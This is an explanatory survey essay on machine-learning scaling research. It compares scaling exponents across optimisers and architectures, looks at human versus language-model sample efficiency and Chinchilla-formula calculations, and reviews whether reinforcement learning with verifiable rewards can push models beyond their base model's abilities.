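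| Muon | 0.40 | 0.27 | 1.90 |
| Scion | 0.34 | 0.24 | 1.80 |

Volkova and colleagues warn against taking the fitted values in the table literally, because a larger exponent can offset a larger coefficient or a higher floor and produce almost the same curve. Taken literally, the values would mean that AdamW improves fastest with scale but levels off at the highest loss. When the researchers left out one run at a time and refitted AdamW's curve, its coefficient for model size was 4,966 ± 4,612.

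One recommended method estimates the exponents from AdamW runs and uses the same exponents for every other optimiser. Each of those optimisers also gets two factors for how efficiently it uses weights and data. This made the estimates much more stable and improved predictions for runs not used in the fit. But the method assumes equal slopes, so it can't detect a difference between them.

### Why exponents from different studies don't compare

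The exponents above range from about 0.05 to 0.49, partly because some are for model size or data and others are for compute. These can't be compared directly. In Liu and Gore's theory, for example, the same models have an exponent of 1/3 for data and 1/6 for compute.

Including a loss floor in the fit also makes a large difference to the exponent. Suppose the floor is 1.7, the total loss is 2.7 and the true exponent is 0.10. Ten times the compute lowers the total loss to 2.49. Fitting these two totals without a floor would give an exponent of 0.034. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, one set of results gives an exponent of 0.074 with a floor and 0.048 without. The paper also finds that the exponent changes with how researchers count compute, for example whether they include the tables that convert tokens to numbers.

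Loss per token is higher when tokens are longer, so a floor estimated with one tokeniser is wrong for another. Converting the whole curve to loss per byte would not change the exponent, but changing the tokeniser also changes what the model has to learn. The training text also affects the exponent. Chen and colleagues' standard transformer had an exponent of 0.1113 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, and 0.1095 on FineWeb-Edu, a version filtered for educational material.

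Tuning can hide a change of slope or exaggerate one. Chen and colleagues found that their modified transformer had a steeper scaling curve than the standard version, but the difference vanished when they trained it with settings tuned for the standard version. Keeping each design's settings the same at all model sizes made the new designs look better than they were. This hurt the standard transformer most, because its best learning rate fell fastest as models grew.

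The exponents 0.093 and 1/6 are therefore measurements of different quantities. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted an estimated floor from the losses of very small models, whereas Liu and Gore used much larger models and estimated the floor as part of the fit. A more reliable test is to train two designs in one study, tune each, and calculate the compute-equivalent gain at several budgets. If the gain keeps growing as the budget increases, the new design has the steeper curve over that range. This test doesn't require knowing the floor.

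### Models that grow during training

Chen and colleagues tested eight designs this way, with compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. They divided a transformer into beginning, middle and end, and tried three changes.

- The boundary operator rescales the numbers passing between sections to a standard size and adds back the output of the beginning.
- Recursion, or looping, reuses the middle section and its weights for more than one pass.
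- Model growth starts training with two passes through the middle and increases this to four partway through. The extra passes can reuse the existing weights or use copies that then train separately.

The table shows each design's compute-equivalent gain over a standard transformer.

| Design | Smallest budgets (about 10^18 FLOP) | Largest budgets (about 10^20 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper standard transformer | 1.08 | 1.08 |
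| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Boundary operator and two separate middle sections | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| The same, growing to four middle sections | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Extra depth alone gave a constant gain, while the gains from the boundary operator and from growth each increased with compute. Recursion did not steepen the curve. A model that used the same middle section twice needed 6 to 8 per cent more compute than one with two separate sections, at both small and large budgets.

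The growing model had an exponent of 0.1168, against 0.1113 for the standard transformer. Halving the reducible loss would therefore take about 380 times the compute with the growing model and about 510 times with the standard transformer. This is a useful reduction, but much smaller than the difference between 1,700 and 64.

Chen and colleagues think the gains come from making better use of depth. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total, so later layers have less effect as the total grows. The boundary operator limits the total's size. Larger models are also deeper, so they have more underused layers for the operator to improve. When the researchers increased only the width, the operator's gain no longer grew with compute, as expected if the gains come from depth. Growing networks during training may help because they learn simple patterns first and don't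 need their full depth until later.

They also trained one growing model with 7.4 billion weights, using eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 below the forecast. They did not train a standard transformer with that much compute, so the estimated 1.8-fold advantage there depends on extending the standard model's curve. Their estimate of a 2.7-fold advantage at 10^25 FLOP depends on extending both curves by several orders of magnitude. The 7.4-billion-weight model matched a 13-billion-weight version of GPT-3 on 22 tasks using about a twentieth of the compute, but the two were trained on different text.

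These results conflict somewhat with the claim that design changes only coefficients, but they don't refute it. Liu and Gore's theory concerns the limit of large models, and designs whose slopes differ in the range from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP might have the same slope at larger scales.

### Other architectures

Evidence from other architectures is mixed. *Coupled Scaling* cites Tay and colleagues (2023), who pretrained different language-model architectures under matched conditions and found that their curves had different shapes and their ranking changed with scale. A constant gain in compute would not change the ranking, although uneven tuning might. Bansal and colleagues (2022), however, found that the data exponent in machine translation stayed stable under several changes.

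The slope seems most likely to change when a design's built-in assumptions match the task. *Coupled Scaling* reports that building the right physical symmetry into networks that predict the forces between atoms changed the exponents for model size, data and compute. On artificial languages with a nested structure, convolutional networks improved faster with scale than transformers did, because their focus on neighbouring symbols suited how the languages were generated. Neither experiment used language models trained on ordinary text.

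Chen and colleagues cite fitted scaling laws that predict a growing advantage for mixture-of-experts language models over dense transformers. A more recent study found a steeper curve for a mixture-of-experts model that runs its middle layers twice. The study used proprietary data, and the two models it compared also differed in width, attention and number of experts, so the steeper curve can't be attributed to the repeated layers alone.

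For real language models, the evidence of a steeper slope is strongest for the move from LSTMs to transformers. It is also fairly good for the boundary operator and model growth, over the range that one group tested. Mixture-of-experts models are plausibly another case. Muon has so far lowered the curve but not steepened it, and the large effects of the natural gradient and feature learning come from simplified models. The move from LSTMs to modern transformers raised the fitted exponent only from 0.067 to 0.093, so a design that raised it from 0.093 to 1/6 would be a much bigger change than any of these.

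## How much data a learner needs

Training requires data as well as compute. Researchers call an algorithm sample-efficient if it needs little data to reach a given level of performance. People seem to be far more sample-efficient than language models, and many critics take this as a sign that current designs lack something important.

In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls this close to a million-fold difference, but that holds only at the top of that range. K2-Horizon's 21.9 trillion training tokens are about 110,000 times his estimate for a person.

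### Whether the comparison is fair

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap 1*, argues that most of the gap is only apparent, partly because children learn from much more than words. The post estimates that everything a child sees, hears and feels, counted in tokens, may match or exceed the text used to train a frontier model. Patel's estimate is tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would reduce the ratio for K2-Horizon to between a few hundred and a few thousand.

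But people don't seem to need most of this input. In a comment on the post, Byrnes says from memory that vision makes up more than 99 per cent of the sensory data that reaches the brain. Yet people blind from birth are about as capable as anyone else, except where sight is directly relevant. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. The amount of sensory data therefore explains little. The kind of data might explain more, since even a deafblind child can move things and feel what happens.

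Another objection is that humans are born already pretrained by evolution. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or 750 megabytes at two bits each, and only a fraction of it concerns the brain. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. Humans therefore can't have inherited anything like a set of trained weights, but they could have inherited a good architecture, a good learning rule and useful drives such as curiosity, all of which are features of a learning algorithm. If evolution explains the gap, a much more sample-efficient algorithm exists, though it took an enormous number of lifetimes to evolve.

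People also bring prior knowledge to a new task, but researchers often compare them with networks that start with none. The post cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who redrew a simple video game so that ladders, monsters and other objects no longer looked like what they were. Players then took more than 20 minutes to finish, up from less than two. Most of these changes barely affected a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller version of the game, because it had never relied on such cues.

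On this view, a teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours is adding 30 hours to many years of experience. Byrnes accepts this, but says no known general algorithm could spend 18 simulated years exploring, reading and watching videos, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The post's author gives a 60 per cent chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-playing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The enlarged version would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current in-car hardware.

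If pretraining corresponds to both evolution and childhood, the fair comparison is between how a pretrained model and an educated adult learn something new. Patel thinks models still do badly in this comparison. Developers pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading criteria, and reinforcement learning then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. The post replies that a model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example in its prompt. That is in-context learning, whereas Patel is describing training, so both can be right.

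A frontier model learns more languages, laws and programming libraries than any person, so some of its extra data goes toward knowledge that no one person has. A fairer test would train a model on one lifetime's worth of text and measure how well it predicts new text.

### What an infinitely large model would save

The brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses. If each one counts as a weight, the brain is at least 20 times as large as a frontier model, which Patel estimates has roughly 5 trillion weights. Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, so size might explain part of why people learn from less data than models do.

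The formula behind Chinchilla scaling gives an estimate of how large that part could be. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted it to more than 400 training runs:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give

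loss = 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 = 1.94

If the model becomes infinitely large, the second term falls to zero. The data term can then rise to 0.0835 + 0.1632 = 0.2467 without changing the total. Solving 410.7/D^0.28 = 0.2467 gives D = 320 billion tokens, so even an infinitely large model needs 23 per cent as much data as the original.

On 200 million tokens, the same infinitely large model would have a loss of 3.64. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens at each step, and a loss of 3.64 to choosing among about 38. If the formula holds, making the model larger can't close a 100,000-fold gap in data. Only a smaller B or a larger β could, and both depend on the text and the rest of the training recipe.

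However, the published constants contain errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of points in a chart in the original paper. They found that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 noticeably distorts the predictions, and that the original fitting program stopped before reaching the best fit. The table shows the calculation with each set of constants.

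| Constants | Model-size term | Data term | Data an infinite model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.083 | 0.163 | 320 billion tokens (23%) |
| Published, before rounding | 0.085 | 0.142 | 270 billion (19%) |
| Refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.081 | 0.075 | 188 billion (13%) |

The correction makes size more valuable, but it only raises the saving from a factor of 4 to about 7. For a model whose compute is split optimally between size and data, Patel's essay gives a factor of about 10, while the formula gives 8.5 with the published constants and 7.1 with the refitted ones.

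Besiroglu and colleagues also showed that the original error bars were much too narrow, since that much precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the data again and found an interval more than forty times as wide as the published one, though the advice to scale model size and data together still held.

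Even a careful fit leaves the constants uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found alternative constants that matched four published sets of runs at least as well as those from the standard method. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training budget, the resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Extrapolating to an infinite model goes much further beyond the data.

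The formula also can't predict what happens when a model trains on the same text many times. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that a model trains on each token once, so D measures both the variety of the text and the amount of training.

### Getting more from the same text

Most developers have had little reason to find out how much more a model could learn from old text, because new text was cheaper. That may be changing. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3 per cent a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. They asked how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. Their main experiments used 200 million tokens, the same number Patel gives for a human childhood.

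The obvious approach, repeating the training text and enlarging the model, helped only up to a point. Beyond that, the models overfitted, meaning they learned the peculiarities of the training text and got worse on new text. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

With much stronger regularisation, loss kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. The method was weight decay, which discourages memorisation by shrinking every weight slightly at each update. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one.

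Ensembles did better still. Kim and colleagues trained several models separately on the same text, with different random starting points and data orders, and averaged their raw scores for the next token. Three models with 300 million weights each beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One theory is that text contains several clues to the same answer, and a single model tends to learn only one of them, while separately trained models learn different ones.

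To express the gains as data savings, the researchers calculated how much text the ordinary recipe would need to reach the same loss.

| Recipe on 200 million tokens | Estimated lowest loss | Data saving at that loss | Saving of the best model actually trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition and larger models | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| With strong regularisation | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| With regularisation and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

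The last column is firmer evidence than the 5.17 figure, which assumes infinitely many models of infinite size. Kim and colleagues got that figure by fitting a curve to the limits of several other fitted curves and extrapolating it.

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but distilling it into a single model keeps most of the benefit. The team had eight models of 300 million weights generate text together, then trained one new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage. More surprisingly, distilling a single model into a new one with the same architecture produced a better model than the first. Neither experiment used new human text, so ordinary training had clearly left useful information in the original text unused.

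The methods also helped a pretrained model, Llama 3.2 3B, learn mathematics. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6 on average across three tests, compared with 39.2 for ordinary training on the full 73 billion. Kim and colleagues describe this as a 17.5-fold reduction in the data needed. But some of the reduction came from tuning. A smaller batch size alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5, while the run on 73 billion kept the original settings.

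When the pretraining experiments were repeated with up to 1.6 billion tokens, the fitted curves for all three recipes had nearly the same data exponent (0.23 to 0.24) and similar floors. The new recipes lower the curve without steepening it, so the proportion of data they save should stay roughly constant as the dataset grows. At that rate, closing a 100,000-fold gap would take about seven separate fivefold improvements.

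### Results from 2026

Later work has found further data savings at similarly small scales. Slowrun, a public challenge, gives entrants 100 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. *q0* (2026) improves on a baseline that already matches what nanochat's standard recipe achieves with ten times as much data, a billion tokens. This tenfold saving isn't comparable with Kim and colleagues' fivefold one because the two use different reference curves.

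Architecture also affects how much data a learner needs. In an ordinary transformer, more computation per token usually means more weights, which makes overfitting easier. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) separates computation from the number of weights by running the same layers repeatedly. With 10 to 100 million words of text, this design could still benefit from extra compute after larger standard models had started to get worse. Chen and colleagues found that looping wasted a little compute when data were plentiful, so the better design seems to depend on whether data or compute is scarce.

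It is less clear that such savings will hold at the scale of frontier models. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) measured how much a repeated or paraphrased token is worth relative to a new one. They trained models with 14 to 600 million weights and found that the value of extra passes over the data levels off, sooner for larger models. With 20 tokens per weight, their fitted formula implies the following:

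| Model size | Most that unlimited repetition can add |
|---|---|
| 30 million weights | About 14 times the original data |
| 600 million | About 4 times |
| 70 billion (extrapolated) | About 0.6 times |

The last row is for a model more than a hundred times larger than any that Qin and colleagues trained. They also kept the batch size fixed and didn't test ensembles. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that training on repeated data requires smaller batches than usual, and that the estimated limit with unlimited compute depends heavily on settings that earlier studies had held fixed. These limits are specific to particular training recipes, so a better recipe could change them.

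Byrnes has a different objection to using such results to compare models with people. A person who replays a memory is usually not paying attention to anything new, so in his view replay takes the place of new input. With Kim and colleagues' settings, an ensemble of five large models goes over its text about 80 times in total. This repetition helps a developer who has run out of new text, but it doesn't show that the models learn as much from one reading as a person does.

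Some researchers are trying to build in better assumptions before a model reads any text. The LessWrong post describes an experiment by Dan Lee and colleagues (2026), who first trained a transformer on 160 million tokens of patterns generated by simple random rules. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Training first on those patterns helped more than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of web text. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern (2024) makes a much more speculative proposal, which he himself rates "unlikely". He suggests that enormous networks trained with very high learning rates on small, carefully filtered datasets would generalise as people do.

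### Whether poor sample efficiency matters

In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that models generalise much worse than people. Generalisation and sample efficiency are closely related, since a learner that generalises well needs fewer examples to cover the same range of cases. Sutskever was puzzled that models did so well on benchmarks but failed so badly in practical use, and he suggested that reinforcement learning or the choice of training data might be the cause. He expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference, but not to transform what models can do. He wouldn't disclose his ideas for a remedy, so outsiders can't test them.

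Patel agrees about the inefficiency but doubts that it matters for many commercial uses. A person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would not be worth training, because they could work on only one project at a time. A model's developer can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions. If teaching a skill cost $1 billion and the model used it in 10 billion sessions, it would cost 10 cents a session. Models have also become better at learning within a session, which reduces how much they must be taught in advance.

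This reply works best for common tasks, where developers can buy or generate as many examples as they need. It is weaker for jobs that keep producing unfamiliar problems. Patel counts software engineering among these jobs, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. Robotics is harder still because physical experience is slow to collect. According to Patel, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough to teach AI systems complex, open-ended physical work.

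## Where reinforcement learning levels off

Reinforcement learning lets developers get around the shortage of human text, because the model produces its own training data by attempting tasks. When a program checks the attempts, as it can for maths and code, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR played a large part in turning language models into reasoning models.

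Scores rise during reinforcement learning, but the rise eventually slows. Researchers disagree about how much the training recipe determines where scores level off and how much the base model does.

### How a model learns from checked answers

For each problem, the model writes several complete answers. It picks every token at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers differ. A program then gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't. A widely used method called GRPO compares the answers with each other:

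advantage = reward of this answer − average reward of all answers to the same problem

Suppose the model writes 16 answers and 4 are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25. (GRPO also divides these numbers by the standard deviation of the rewards.) The update makes the tokens in correct answers more probable and those in wrong answers less probable, in proportion to the advantage. Every token in a correct answer gets credit, including those in any detour that didn't help. The updated model then attempts more problems, and the cycle repeats.

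If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts will fail all 16 about 85 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds once in 10,000 will do so 99.8 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that this isn't yet practical for language models, because there are too many possible outputs and a model with random weights would almost never earn a reward. A model with a vocabulary the size of K2-Horizon's would have about a one in 10^54 chance of producing a particular ten-token answer at random.

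### The ScaleRL experiments

The largest public study of how this training scales is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, and used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion weights on a set of about 53,000 maths problems. The team kept 1,000 of these problems out of training and had the model attempt each of them 16 times after every 100 updates. The average share of correct answers, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

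R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

One of the largest changes in A came from a detail of arithmetic. In these experiments, one group of chips writes the answers and another calculates the updates. The copy of the model that writes the answers is often a few updates old, so the algorithm corrects each token's contribution by a ratio:

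ratio = probability of the token on the training chips / probability of the token on the generating chips

If both copies have the same weights, the ratio should be exactly 1. But the two groups of chips run different software, and rounding makes their probabilities differ slightly. If one copy gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the other gives it 0.51, the ratio is off by about 2 per cent even though the model has learned nothing. When Khatri and colleagues switched the model's final layer to 32-bit numbers on both sides, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

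To see how much this matters, suppose that both versions start from a score of 0.2, with B = 1 and the same C_mid.

| Compute | Score if A = 0.52 | Score if A = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of C_mid | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| C_mid | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 10 times C_mid | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| 100 times C_mid | 0.52 | 0.61 |

The two recipes are almost impossible to tell apart at a tenth of C_mid, but at ten times C_mid the better one scores 0.57, which the other can't reach with any amount of compute.

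The team tested many other choices, at first by changing one thing at a time in a baseline recipe.

| Choice | Main effect |
|---|---|
| CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO (three loss functions) | Higher A |
| Larger batches | Higher A, slower start |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher A, slower start |
| A larger model | Higher A |
| Leaving out problems the model already solves at least 90 per cent of the time | Higher A |
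| Sending new weights to the generating chips without waiting for a batch to finish | Higher B, similar A |
| How to rescale the advantages | Little effect on either |
| More answers per problem but fewer problems per batch | Little effect on either |

Larger batches and longer answers give worse results in short runs but better results in long ones, so a developer who relied only on small experiments would choose the wrong batch size and answer length for a long run.

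The distinction between choices that move A and choices that move B is less stable than the table suggests. Khatri and colleagues combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, then put back one baseline setting at a time and trained each version for up to 16,000 GPU-hours. Nearly all the versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they got there. With a common ceiling, for example, B was 2.01 for CISPO and 1.77 for DAPO. If C_mid were also the same, CISPO would need 3.0 times C_mid to make 90 per cent of the total gain, and DAPO 3.5 times.

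Even the change in precision made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model with the other improvements in place, though it still helped a larger one. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists precision and the design of the loss among the choices that mainly affect efficiency. That description fits the full recipe but not the baseline. Several of the improvements probably protect against the same instability, so a recipe would need only some of them to avoid a low ceiling.

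### How much a fitted ceiling means

The curve predicts well within the range tested. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the scores up to 100,000. Three repeats of the same recipe gave values of A within about 0.02 of each other, so the rise from 0.52 to 0.61 is unlikely to be due to chance.

The ceiling, A, is a value fitted to one model and one set of problems. The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so A is also weak evidence about other kinds of task. A larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher ceiling and beat the smaller model's score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Changing the rounding in one layer also moves the ceiling, so it isn't a limit of the learning algorithm, let alone of what AI can learn.

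It is also hard to establish that a ceiling exists. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both the S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling, to the first 200 updates of two training runs. The two curves were often almost identical over that range. When the team continued to 350 updates, nearly doubling the compute, the model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on maths and code levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Both were versions of the same base model, so the training data alone changed which curve fitted better.

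### The case that the base model sets the limit

Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the model already produces. It might therefore only make a model more reliable at what it could do before. To test this, researchers use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then for that problem

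pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of a test's two problems in 5 per cent of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is nine times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model can solve more of the test if it has enough attempts.

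*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in real models. It compared base or instruction-tuned models with versions trained with reinforcement learning, on maths, code and problems with images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but their starting models caught up and overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. On the maths and science benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts kept falling.

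With so many attempts, a model could reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a set of school maths questions. The base model had written at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. Guessing can't explain the results on code either, since a program has to pass all its tests. The base model also gave high probability to the solutions the trained model wrote, though they checked this on only two problems.

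Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave very similar results, so small changes to the algorithm don't seem to help. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did help. A 7-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. This suggests that a network of that size can represent a wider range of solutions than reinforcement learning had found, in which case the limit was in the training, not the architecture.

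Pass@k does not measure usefulness, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who can't tell which of 128 answers is correct gains nothing from the base model's wider coverage. For that person, a model that is right on the first attempt has, in practice, a new ability. Yue and colleagues also left open whether much longer training would eventually take a model beyond its base.

### Evidence that training can go further

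ProRL, a 2025 project, trained a small model with 1.5 billion weights for about 2,000 updates on a mixture of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, the trained model found solution strategies that the base model could not.

In later experiments, the result depended on the task. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 48,000 maths problems and allowed up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. On maths tests, the trained model usually did better than the base model with one attempt and worse with 1,024, as in the earlier study. On BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solves, training raised success on one attempt from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and success within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a programming test.

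They also used a language model to classify the strategies in 3,840 of the trained model's answers. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per problem, compared with 3.24 for the base model. But in 12.7 per cent of its answers, it used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same problem. These strategies may not be new, because if the base model uses a strategy 2 per cent of the time, there is a 72 per cent chance that 16 answers won't include it.

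*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports a stronger-looking result that has the same problem. Among problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, some became solvable during training, while the model stopped solving other problems. A base model with a one in 1,000 chance of success on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77 per cent of the time, so it might have solved some of these problems in another 256 attempts without any training. A more telling result is that pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's when training was limited to problems with no success in eight attempts. Ordinary training may reduce coverage because it keeps using problems that the model can already solve.

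Researchers can study this more closely in chess because they can list every legal move and estimate the probability a model gives it. Shen and colleagues trained small models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, the training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already favoured. On harder ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move with a probability below 5 per cent into the model's top three. It also made wrong moves more likely on hard puzzles, which helps explain why pass@16 hardly improved in the larger models.

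Studies of what happens inside language models also report different results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and clearly present by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which outputs the model produced but not how it internally represented arithmetic errors. Both findings can be true, since a model may gain some features while its representation of arithmetic errors stays the same.

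### What would reconcile the two sides

Much of the disagreement depends on how rare a solution has to be before it counts as new. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Pass@1,024 then rises from about 10 to 64 per cent. This looks like a wider range of abilities if one counts solved problems, but like more frequent use of an existing ability if one compares probabilities. Cheng and colleagues prove that a model which only reweights a fixed set of strategies can gain or lose coverage in this way, depending on whether training strengthens or suppresses the rare strategies that a test requires.

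When a solution has many steps, a small increase in the reliability of each step can look like a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that this happens because the chances of getting each step right multiply. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps, each succeeds independently, and the model can't correct its mistakes. If each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises that to 95 per cent, it succeeds about once in 13. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that it would have failed in any realistic number of attempts. It can then earn rewards on that problem and keep improving, much as the models in Ran-Milo and colleagues' experiments learned from short problems how to solve long ones.

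A better test would directly estimate how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions. It would use problems written after pretraining and count only solutions with valid reasoning. It would also compare training recipes designed to keep rare solutions, because *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes a good case that preserving rare solutions, strengthening known ones and discovering new ones are separate tasks. Ordinary training mainly strengthens known solutions. If recipes that explore more still never produced a solution the base model couldn't reach, the claim of a hard limit would be much stronger.

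The results of reinforcement learning depend heavily on the base model. Shen and colleagues found that models with lower pretraining loss scored higher at chess after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of −0.99 at the highest compute level. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. The same pattern appeared in a language model with 1 billion weights that they trained on maths. For the smallest chess model in their main comparison, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as total compute increased.

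The evidence fits a soft limit better than a hard one. The base model determines which problems give a useful training signal at the start, and training on those can bring others within reach. How far this goes depends on the choice of problems, the amount of exploration and the length of training, all of which designers can change.

### Whether reasoning models changed the overall trend

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. The method uses a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores within one family of models to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would have needed to match the reasoning model. On a set of difficult science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1.

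The gain could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to a hundredfold. Outsiders don't know for certain which base model each reasoning model came from, and some of the difference may come from other improvements made at the same time. The estimate also includes the benefit of thinking for longer, since a chain of thought gives the network more sequential computation. Epoch AI could separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking. The two contributed about equally, which would mean a factor of roughly three each if the total were ten.

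The gains were also uneven. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. Maths improved a lot, while creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken barely did, probably because maths answers are much easier to check than stories.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* measures the trend across the whole field using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It covers 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025 and fits two connected straight lines to the best scores over time. In the best fit, the lines meet at 8 April 2024, when the rate of improvement rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90 per cent interval for the ratio of the two rates is 1.3 to 3.1.

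The timing fits reasoning models less well than it first appears. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated change. The 90 per cent interval for the date of the change, March 2023 to August 2024, also ends before that release. Part of the early rise came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a non-reasoning model listed under May 2024 with a score of 132.3, about five points above the previous month's best model.

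The early date doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause. The two lines have to meet, so they can't represent a sudden jump. If reasoning models produced a jump in late 2024, the fit could place the bend some months earlier as a result. The data also include only 17 record-setting models, many with wide error ranges, and the analysts did not compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve.

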